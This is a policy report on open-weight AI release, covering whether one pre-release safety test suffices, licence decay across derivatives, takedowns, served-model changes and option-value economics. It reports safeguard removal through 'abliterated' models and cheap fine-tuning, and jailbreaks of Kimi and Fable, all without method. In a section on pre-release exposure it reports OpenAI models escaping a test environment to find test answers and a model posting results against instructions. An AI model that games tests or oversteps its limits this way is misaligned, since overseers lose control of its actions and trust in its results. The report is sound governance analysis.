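# Open-weight release and the single-gate model of AI safety testing

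## What the single-gate model of testing assumes about a release

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight artificial intelligence (AI) model, which are the numbers it learned in training. The single-gate model of AI safety testing assumes that one round of tests before one release decision is enough to judge an AI system's risk. Open-weight release seems to suit this assumption unusually well, because published weights don't change and nobody can recall them. But anyone who has the weights can also train them further, attach new tools to them and run them on more hardware, so the danger may change long after the tests end. Researchers and developers disagree on whether this later change invalidates the single-gate model or only calls for a stricter gate.

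### Weights, open release and served models

The systems behind chatbots consist largely of weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the system produces useful text or code. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run or alter the model without asking its developer. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control all of a customer's interactions with the helper, while an open-weight developer lets people take the helper home and do what they like with it.

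A served model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Anthropic's Claude models work this way. The provider chooses which version users get, can place filters around it and can watch for misuse.

An open-weight release always contains the weights and may also contain documentation, a licence and code, but it seldom contains everything that went into the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the governance organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that people often call such models "open source" although most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires more than weights. None of the sixteen notable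 open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Some releases are fuller, and Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, describes a Swiss public consortium that published a national model with its weights, data and training code. The weights matter most for safety testing because they are all a stranger needs to run or change the model. Leaving out the data and code mainly prevents outsiders from reproducing the training.

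Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised processors even in a reduced-precision form, which would cost about $200,000 to buy, excluding servers. People can also rent such machines. A small model distilled from (trained to imitate) the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1, however, runs on a personal computer.

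People who do have the hardware can change what they downloaded in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which changes its weights. A law firm might train a model on its old contracts so that new drafts follow the house style. Scaffolding is software around the model, such as tools, memory or a loop that lets it act repeatedly, and it leaves the weights unchanged. For example, a traveller might connect a model to a browser and a calendar so that it can book a trip instead of describing one. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. Having a model attempt a hard crossword a hundred times and keeping the best attempt takes more inference compute than a single try. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise altering published weights. A compressed copy that fits on a laptop is a common example.

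Open-weight models are now close to the best served ones. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time, while the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

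### From the first test to the release decision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, is a convenient example of a testing regime because it covers both closed and open releases. It addresses catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of human control over AI. Before testing, Meta's staff write down what they expect the model can do and how the company plans to deploy it, and they choose comparable models to measure it against. They also work with experts to identify how someone might use such a model to cause a catastrophe.

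The next step is capability testing, which can include automated evaluations, red teaming (in which people play the part of attackers), and uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people with a task). Meta typically tests a version of the model without safety measures to find out how dangerous it would be without them. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to assign the model a risk level of critical, high, or moderate and lower. That level determines which protections the company must put in place before it can consider deployment.

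Staff then add the safeguards and test whether they are adequate. One of the two executives considers the residual risk, the danger that remains with the safeguards in place, and decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or demand further safeguards.

OpenAI has a similar procedure with different labels. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open new routes and so also needs safeguards during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. These rules may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI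 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Government institutes measure capability too, and not only before a release. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). People could already download those open-weight models, so the estimate came too late to stop their release, but governments and developers can use it when they weigh the next one.

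Neither company holds a pure single-gate model. Meta promises a new report when it re-releases a model with changes, such as new tools or scaffolding, that materially raise its dangerous capabilities. It also promises to update a report after a major incident, or when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. For a model that Meta serves itself, an update can lead to a new decision, such as adding a filter or withdrawing a feature. Once the weights are public, updating the report does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

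### Four assumptions behind a single gate

A test before release can establish that a model is safe only if several assumptions hold about the release and what follows it. Each can fail separately, so it helps to name each one.

- One decision: there is one identifiable moment at which the developer releases the model. This is false if access widens by degrees or new versions keep arriving, so that no date divides the time before release from the time after.
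- Fixed object: what the developer tested is what people go on using. This is false if the version in use differs from the tested one in ways that affect its risk.
- Last control: the developer uses its main power over the model's risk at the gate. This is false if the developer can still do a great deal later, by repairing the model, blocking users or withdrawing it.
- Lasting estimate: the risk that the developer estimated at the gate stays roughly right afterwards. This is false if the danger later grows or shrinks considerably, whether because somebody gets more out of the same weights or because the world around them has changed.

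### The thesis and the case against it

The single-gate model assumes that release is one decision, that the tested model stays fixed afterward, that the decision is the developer's last chance to control the model, and that the estimate from testing stays valid. This report tests the thesis that open-weight release meets the first three assumptions far better than a served model does, and that only the fourth is seriously in dispute.

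A served model usually passes through several release decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, for use inside the company and for use by the public. Meta may try a model on a limited percentage of its users before it opens access to everyone. With open weights, the decisive event is the upload, which Raschka dates to 4 November 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer can give selected outsiders access beforehand, but the upload is still a distinct step. Tse and colleagues note that a company cannot close a model once it is open, though it can open a closed one later.

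Released weights also stay fixed, unlike a served model. Providers increasingly update their models without full retraining, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and testing has to keep pace. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the version behind an API can change without notice. Somebody who runs a model on local machines can keep the same version for as long as they like, and a test result for that file of weights will still describe it in ten years.

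A provider that serves a model keeps control over its use, because it can monitor requests, limit their number and shut out a user at any time. A developer that has published weights can do none of this to people who run their own copies. Safety filters shipped with the model do little to stop a determined user, who can easily switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it is also impossible to roll back all existing copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every action before release more important. That is a good reason to take the gate seriously, but it is not evidence that the gate works, because the last measurement before release can still be a poor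 one.

A risk estimate made at release may not stay accurate, even if nobody modifies the weights. Risk depends partly on what else is available, so many analysts speak of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Risk also depends on defences. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can fall above or below the acceptable level depending on how much harm a society can absorb at the time of release. Rival models and defences keep developing after release, so the estimate may turn out too high as easily as too low.

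Critics of the thesis can also argue that model weights harm nobody until somebody runs them, and that what people run is often no longer what the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, argues that a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing can remove a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A model that passed its tests can therefore have any number of derivatives that would have failed, and nobody has to test those before using them. A provider can detect the same attack when it comes through a fine-tuning service and can revoke access, but nobody can do either with downloaded weights. The models in use also differ more from the tested model with each generation of derivatives.

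Such derivatives are common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which refers to a way of stripping out a model's refusals. Altered models are therefore easy to find, though it is unclear from the count how many are capable enough to be dangerous. The largest models have some protection because fine-tuning and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise. But Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves.

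If the critics are right, a single gate works worst for open-weight releases. The developer has one opportunity to test, tests something other than what people will use, and cannot correct the mistake after release. A provider that tests a served model badly can still test it again and change what it serves.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the object. The fixed-object assumption holds exactly if the object is the published file, but if it is all the systems that people will build from the file, the assumption fails unless the developer's tests cover those systems too. Tse and colleagues want tests to do this. They think a developer should assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and should consider a range of possible variants instead of one deployed system. OpenAI tried something similar with its gpt-oss models in 2025. If such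 tests succeed, later derivatives fall within the range the developer has already examined, and the objection becomes a demand for a stricter gate.

It is less clear whether developers can succeed with scaffolding and inference compute than with fine-tuning. Meta says that it looks for the upper bound of risk by testing a model with the scaffolding and tools available for the planned deployment, but no developer can test with tools that other people will invent two years later. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test draws out of a model and what the model's weights make possible. If developers can predict the size of this gap, they can allow for it by requiring a safety margin at the gate between the measured capability and the level they judge dangerous. If they cannot, even a careful test may become outdated, and the developer of a published model will be unable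 to act on that discovery.

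## What can be taken back after release: published weights and served models

A developer that learns after publishing a model that it is dangerous can delete the files from the site where it posted them, change the licence, or ask cloud companies not to run the model. Any of these may make the model harder to find or use, but none removes it from the computers of people who already have it. A company that serves a model can change nearly everything about it overnight, although it can't undo the harm that users have already done.

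### How published weights spread

Developers usually publish weights by uploading them to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and every download creates another complete copy. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. That figure overstates the number of people downloading the model, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but even a small fraction of those downloads leaves more copies than anyone could trace.

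People then copy the files elsewhere. Some keep them on company servers, and others post mirrors, which are duplicates under another account or on another site. They can also use a peer-to-peer network, in which users' computers send files directly to one another. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a model the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023 through the peer-to-peer system BitTorrent. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on. The file stays available as long as the people sharing it hold all the pieces between them, so from the first day there was no central copy that Mistral or anyone else could delete to take the model down.

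Weights can also spread this way against the developer's wishes. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. By 8 March, The Verge had reported that the model had leaked online. Every approved researcher held a full copy, so any one of them could end the restriction by sharing the files.

The last step is modification. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Some of these have been modified again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the same site, found that 7% of model downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. An effective recall would have to reach fine-tuned and compressed copies too, since they keep most of the original's abilities, but each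 has a new name and is usually in someone else's account.

### Removing the weights from a hosting site

The clearest case of an attempted withdrawal is the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images of children. The publisher eventually pulled the model, but copies still circulate widely. It had already spread by then, and the people most determined to misuse it had no reason to delete their copies. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making sexual images of children.

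In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met leading developers to discuss limits on their most advanced systems. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing a Chinese model after release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. He thinks companies might still take models down from their main pages to comply formally. Two of Reuters' sources said that any restrictions might apply only to future models, for which NTIA also expects restrictions on weights to be most effective.

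Removing a model from a major hosting site sometimes has a practical effect. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told NTIA that most material posted publicly online stays obscure unless platforms help people find it. Removal takes away the search listing, the instructions and the link that other software uses to download the model automatically. If few people have noticed the model, this may come close to a recall. Copies of a famous model appear on other sites within hours, so removing the original mostly inconveniences people who wouldn't have looked for another copy.

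Developers of open-weight models have the same difficulty with repairs. In September 2026, the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in about a week and obtained instructions for making chemical weapons, CBS News reported. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had received no answer when CBS published its report. Even if Moonshot had responded promptly, it could have repaired only the version it serves and any weights it published later, and anyone with the old file could have gone on running it.

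### Changing the licence

A licence sets out what people may do with the weights. A developer can change the terms for future copies, but people who already have the model generally keep the permissions they received. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, under which OpenAI published gpt-oss, grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission, so a developer that later regrets the release cannot withdraw that permission.

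Other licences restrict use from the start. Google's terms for its Gemma models, described in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), prohibit certain uses, including producing pornography, and require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to pass on the terms too. In principle, such terms give a developer grounds to order a user to stop. But the order only makes sense to someone who knows the terms apply, and a file of weights does not include them.

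In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how far such terms carry over to derived models. In October 2025 they collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. They used the model pages and metadata to reconstruct 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from. They identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds, for example by forbidding surveillance or malware, and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away, where each step is one act of fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar modification. A rule-based program judged whether each licence contained ethical restrictions. In a check against 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, 96% of the licences the program flagged contained ethical restrictions, and it flagged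 91% of the licences that contained them.

The restrictions disappeared quickly from the public record. The share of descendants that still showed them followed a curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps. If R(h) is the share after h steps, the curve is roughly

R(h) = R(0) × 2^(−h/1.31)

On this curve, about 59% of the starting level remains after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. But the model's abilities largely pass to its descendants with the weights.

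Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public records which terms apply to a given descendant. The answer is no if the model's own licence information is missing. It is also no if the information is ambiguous, for instance because an ancestor has no licence information or because the model merges parents with conflicting terms. With UM(h) as the share of models with missing evidence after h steps and UA(h) as the share with ambiguous evidence, the auditable share is

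D(h) = 1 − (UM(h) + UA(h))

The auditable share was 38% after one step, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, and then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the depth at which this share drops below 20%, which puts it at seven steps. The result doesn't depend much on the threshold, since 10% also gives seven steps and 30% gives six.

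The seven-step figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most descendants are only a few steps from the original and nearly two-thirds of models were already impossible to audit after the first step. A model can also be auditable without complying with the rules. The auditable share includes models with a permissive licence even though the public record shows that an ancestor's licence was restrictive.

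Openness by itself does not seem to be the cause. Xu and colleagues ran a comparison on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages, starting from packages under the strict GPL licence. On a scale where 1 is the most restrictive, the average licence fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42 over the next three. A software package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, while a fine-tuned model need not name its parent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the PyPI curve tracks how strict a licence is in general, while the model curve tracks ethical restrictions.

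Other audits had similar results. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from models to the software projects that use them. Licences with AI-specific use restrictions were kept in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 91.9% for permissive licences. A project's licence may cover only its own code, so a changed label does not always prove a breach. Still, people who read only that licence would rarely learn that the model came with restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or restricted access as well as licence labels, though LLaMA's leak shows that restricted access can fail once many people hold the files.

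A hosting site could do better than the developer by making uploaders state their terms. Xu and colleagues simulated several rules of this kind. Under two of them, a model with no stated licence takes on terms from its ancestors. Neither rule extended the seven-step horizon when the site enforced it for fewer than half of the unlabelled models, because many of them have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. The third rule requires every model to have a declared licence and assumes restrictive terms if there are none to inherit. It extended the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and to 19.8 at 75%. Such a rule would help outsiders see which terms apply, but it would not make anyone obey them. Xu and colleagues also stress that legal duties don't lapse when the public record of them disappears.

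The terms discussed so far were on the model's page when people copied it. A later change of licence is at a disadvantage because it reaches only people who return to the page. It probably mainly affects companies with legal departments, which may stop using the model. It can also give a hosting site a reason to refuse new uploads. A site that wanted to remove existing derivatives could find many of them with a method like Xu and colleagues' reconstruction. In a check on 417 repositories, using GPT-5's reading as the standard, the method found about 94% of the existing links, and about 94% of the links it reported were correct. But it relies on what uploaders disclose, so it would miss many derivatives whose makers hide their origin.

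### Cloud hosts and the cost of running a large model

Takedowns work better on large models than on small ones. NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a company can receive a legal request. A small model running on a laptop has no hosting company to contact.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an extreme case, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, the file is about 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Running the model at a useful speed is much harder than storing it, because the weights have to be in the fast memory of many processors at once. Llama 3.1 405B, which is about a seventh of the size, needs eight processors. If the requirement grew in proportion,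 Kimi K3 would need more than fifty, which would cost about $1.4 million. This is a rough extrapolation, since newer processors have more memory and the degree of compression greatly affects the result, but few individuals own nearly that much hardware.

An engineer at Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models' weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. Zhipu publishes such models, so its staff have an interest in this conclusion. The argument also depends on an attacker needing to run the models at scale. A single attacker may need only one copy running for a few days, and can rent the machines for far less than they cost to buy.

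Refusal by cloud companies would matter most to that attacker. Many cloud companies offer popular models as a ready-made service, and each can drop a model from its list in an afternoon. Ordinary customers would then switch to something else. A customer who rents bare machines and loads the files is harder to stop, because the company would have to inspect what its customers run and recognise a renamed or fine-tuned model. A customer turned away in one country can also try a provider in another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as easily as any other file, rather than to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. It therefore argues that governments should control hardware, with safeguards against political abuse, and that closing access to models would by itself push the problem where it is harder to see.

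Governments currently have few ways to control published weights. Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tool for doing so. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect.

Old models also lose users as people switch to better open-weight models. A dangerous model will then have fewer users, and hosts may eventually stop offering it. This does less to prevent deliberate misuse, because somebody with a working tool for one harmful purpose doesn't need the newest one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, was still in wide circulation years later, when far better image generators existed. Falling hardware costs also make old models accessible to more people, since a small firm may be able to run a model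 in a few years that only a data centre can run today.

### How a served model changes after launch

Besides its weights, filters and tools, a served model usually has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before each conversation. The provider keeps all of these on its own computers, so a change to any of them can reach every user on their next request.

In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o, then one of its main models, to its previous version after people outside the company found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have reversed in the same way.

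Claude Fable 5 went through more changes in less time. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Researchers at Amazon still found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

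On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, disabled both models for everyone. The withdrawal was quick, but it also cut off businesses that had built Fable into their own software.

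Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the model came back. The company judged the bypass minor because several weaker models it tested could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable's blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, and it is also the source for the claim that government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

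The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, but Anthropic's later changes loosened restrictions. On 7 August it relaxed Fable's biology filters, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the next version, Fable 5.1, began to let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways of exploiting them. Each change gave the public access to abilities that filters had blocked. For safety testing, these were small releases, and a test of Fable as it stood on 9 June would not have covered them.

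Users cannot always tell when a served model has changed. In a post of 10 June, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's plan to make Fable less useful to people using it to develop competing models. The company said it might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or apply a light form of fine-tuning, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two people who send requests to "Fable 5" on the same day may therefore be using different systems.

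A provider can also act against individual users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, cyberattacks and fraud. In the five biological cases it describes, Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic also bans accounts routinely. Its transparency figures (Anthropic, 2026) count 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of all its policies.

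These powers have limits. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, notes that the users in the biological cases had got round regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. In one of the cyber cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. A banned user loses access to the model but keeps any answers already received and any data already stolen. Banned users may also return under another name or switch to an open-weight model, where no provider monitors their use.

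Even so, a served model passes through many small gates rather than one. OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o and Fable's suspension, new classifier and looser biology filters were all separate decisions, and each drew on evidence from real use after launch. The provider can get any of these decisions wrong, but it can usually correct the mistake with another, and being able to do so is more valuable when the risk is more uncertain.

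### Exposure before publication

People often use an open-weight model before its weights are uploaded. Cheung and Wang report that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but did not upload the full weights until 27 July. By then, developers had already ranked it first in blind tests of website coding. Kimi K3 was in effect a served model for those eleven days, so any test meant to come before all public use had to be complete by 16 July. Moonshot could still have cancelled the upload during that time. A developer can plan such an interval as a staged release and use what it learns to decide whether to publish the weights.

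A model can do harm before the public knows it exists. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, a more capable unreleased model and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards broke out of a test environment and into a Hugging Face database, apparently to find the answers to the test. In the other, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its results private and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew that model, improved its safeguards and put it back into use inside the company. These were closed models, but a developer that intends to publish weights also has to run the model first, and a gate at upload comes too late to prevent harm at that stage.

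Theft and leaks can remove the gate. An employee with access to the weights could hand them to a foreign government, and according to Transformer, security at AI companies is poor enough that outsiders might get hold of internal models too. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese officials suggested at the Ministry of Commerce's meetings with developers that anyone who leaks or steals AI technology could be prosecuted under national security law. A leaked model spreads just as a published one does, though nobody has decided to release it. The consequences are worse for a provider that never meant to publish, because its safety case may rest on filters and bans that do not come with the stolen file. Whether a model remains available only as a served model therefore depends on security as well as on the developer's intentions.

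Competitors can also copy some of a served model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without stealing its weights. Anthropic says one such case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The copy is usually imperfect, but its maker controls it completely and can publish it.

A developer may also publish weights without any safety gate. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3.2 in late 2025, its documentation mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer notes that DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, and says the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Outsiders could easily see when the release became irreversible, but could not tell whether anyone had tested the model first.

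These cases weaken the assumption of a single decision more than the other two assumptions. An open-weight developer makes several choices that expose people to a model, starting with its own internal use. Publication still differs from the earlier choices, which the developer can reverse by stopping internal use or closing a served preview. The thesis holds if the gate means the last point at which the developer can prevent uncontrolled copying, but not if it means the first point at which the model can hurt someone.

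### The first three assumptions compared

| Assumption | Published weights | Served model |
|---|---|---|
| One decision: there is one identifiable moment of release | Mostly holds. The first full upload is a distinct and final step, but internal use, a served preview or a leak can expose people earlier. | Fails. In the two months after launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5, restored it with a new classifier and loosened its biology filters. |
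| Fixed object: people go on using what the developer tested | Holds for the published file, which anyone can keep unchanged. Fails for the many derivatives, whose origins and terms soon become hard to trace. | Fails. The provider can change the weights, system prompt, filters and tools at any time, sometimes without telling users. |
| Last control: the developer uses its main power over risk at the gate | Holds closely. Takedowns, new licences and refusals by cloud hosts slow the spread, mainly of large or obscure models, but existing copies remain. | Fails while the weights stay secure. The provider can repair or withdraw the model and ban users, but cannot undo harm already done. |

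## How irreversibility changes the decision to release

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, while one that serves the model or withholds it can still change its mind. In the 1970s, economists worked out how this asymmetry should affect a decision, using the example of natural land that nobody could restore once it was built on. They found that when people expect to learn more soon, keeping a choice open has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. The argument favours caution about publishing weights, but only if the developer can learn something useful before it publishes.

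### The economics of choices that nobody can undo

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, set out the idea. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who doesn't know what the forests will be worth to later generations might average the possible values and compare the result with the benefits of the road. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. The argument therefore doesn't depend on any special fear of disaster.

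*Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains the reasoning with a forest that its owner can either clear for farming or preserve. If the owner waits one period, he learns how valuable the forest is. Preserving it for both periods yields 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is not, while clearing it after the wait yields 140 either way. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. An owner who commits at the start to preserving the forest forever may end up with 60, and one who clears it at the start can never get the 320.

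Option value is the extra value of keeping such a choice open. It requires uncertainty, a step that cannot be undone, and a chance to learn before taking it. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that people in a laboratory experiment took less irreversible positions when they expected more information, much as Henry's theory predicts.

AI developers have reasoned similarly. When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it offered the model through an API instead of publishing the weights. In a comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it did this partly because it could not adjust access to an open model if harmful uses appeared. Another reason was that selling access would help pay for its research, so option value was not the only consideration.

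### A two-period example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a finished model that brings society a benefit b of 10 in each period that people can use it. The probability p that the model is dangerous is 5%. If it is, it also causes harm h of 150 in each of those periods. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is dangerous, even if no one has used it.

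In any period when people use the model without knowing whether it is dangerous, its expected value is b − ph = 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. The developer has three choices.

If the developer publishes the model now, the model stays in use for both periods whatever the developer learns, which is worth 2 × 2.5 = 5. If the developer serves the model now instead, it gets the same 2.5 in the first period and withdraws the model if it proves dangerous. The second period is then worth 10 with 95% probability and nothing otherwise, or 9.5 on average, for a total of 2.5 + 9.5 = 12. If the developer holds the model back and publishes it in the second period only if it is safe, it gets 9.5.

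Publishing now is the worst of the three options, even though its expected value is 5. A planner of the kind Henry criticised would publish, because they would compare that 5 only with the zero from never releasing the model.

The break-even probabilities show how likely danger must be before waiting becomes the better choice. Serving beats waiting if

(b − ph) + (1 − p)b > (1 − p)b, which means p < b/h

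Publishing beats waiting if

2(b − ph) > (1 − p)b, which means p < b/(2h − b)

With these numbers, serving is better than waiting if the probability is below 6.7%, but publishing is better than waiting only if it is below 3.4%. If the developer could not wait and learn, publishing would also be worthwhile up to 6.7%, because the only alternative would be to do nothing. The chance to learn therefore roughly halves the risk a developer should accept when it publishes.

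The harm h should include only the marginal risk of the release, so it may be much smaller if similar models are already public (a later section covers how much smaller). The table shows the same calculation with h = 30.

| | Formula | h = 150 | h = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of publishing now | 2(b − ph) | 5 | 17 |
| Value of serving now and withdrawing if dangerous | (b − ph) + (1 − p)b | 12 | 18 |
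| Value of waiting and publishing if safe | (1 − p)b | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Serving beats waiting if p is below | b/h | 6.7% | 33% |
| Publishing beats waiting if p is below | b/(2h − b) | 3.4% | 20% |

With the lower harm, publishing now is far better than waiting and almost as good as serving. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives this kind of reason for publishing Inkling, the American company's first model. The company's tests suggested that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, some of which were at least as capable in the dangerous areas. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company still only previewed a lighter version, Inkling-Small, when it put Inkling's weights online in July, and planned to release the lighter model's weights after testing.

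The estimate of harm matters more here than the option value. Cutting h from 150 to 30 raises the threshold for publishing almost sixfold, while accounting for the chance to learn only halves it, so a sophisticated rule for when to wait won't make up for a badly wrong estimate of harm. The OECD describes a similar finding from a study of Costa Rican forests, in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right.

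### What the ability to withdraw is worth

In the original example, serving is worth 12 and publishing is worth 5. The difference of 7 equals p(h − b), the probability of danger multiplied by the net loss the developer avoids by withdrawing a dangerous model. With h = 30, the difference is only 1.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two ways economists measure the value of waiting. The first is the value of learning to a developer that has already decided to wait. Waiting is worth 2.5 if the developer learns nothing and publishes in the second period, and 9.5 if it can learn first, so learning is worth 7. The second is the net gain from waiting instead of publishing now, which is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. This is smaller because waiting also gives up a period of use. Writers on the environment often call the first measure "quasi-option value"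 and writers on finance call the second "option value", though the OECD uses "quasi-option value" for the second.

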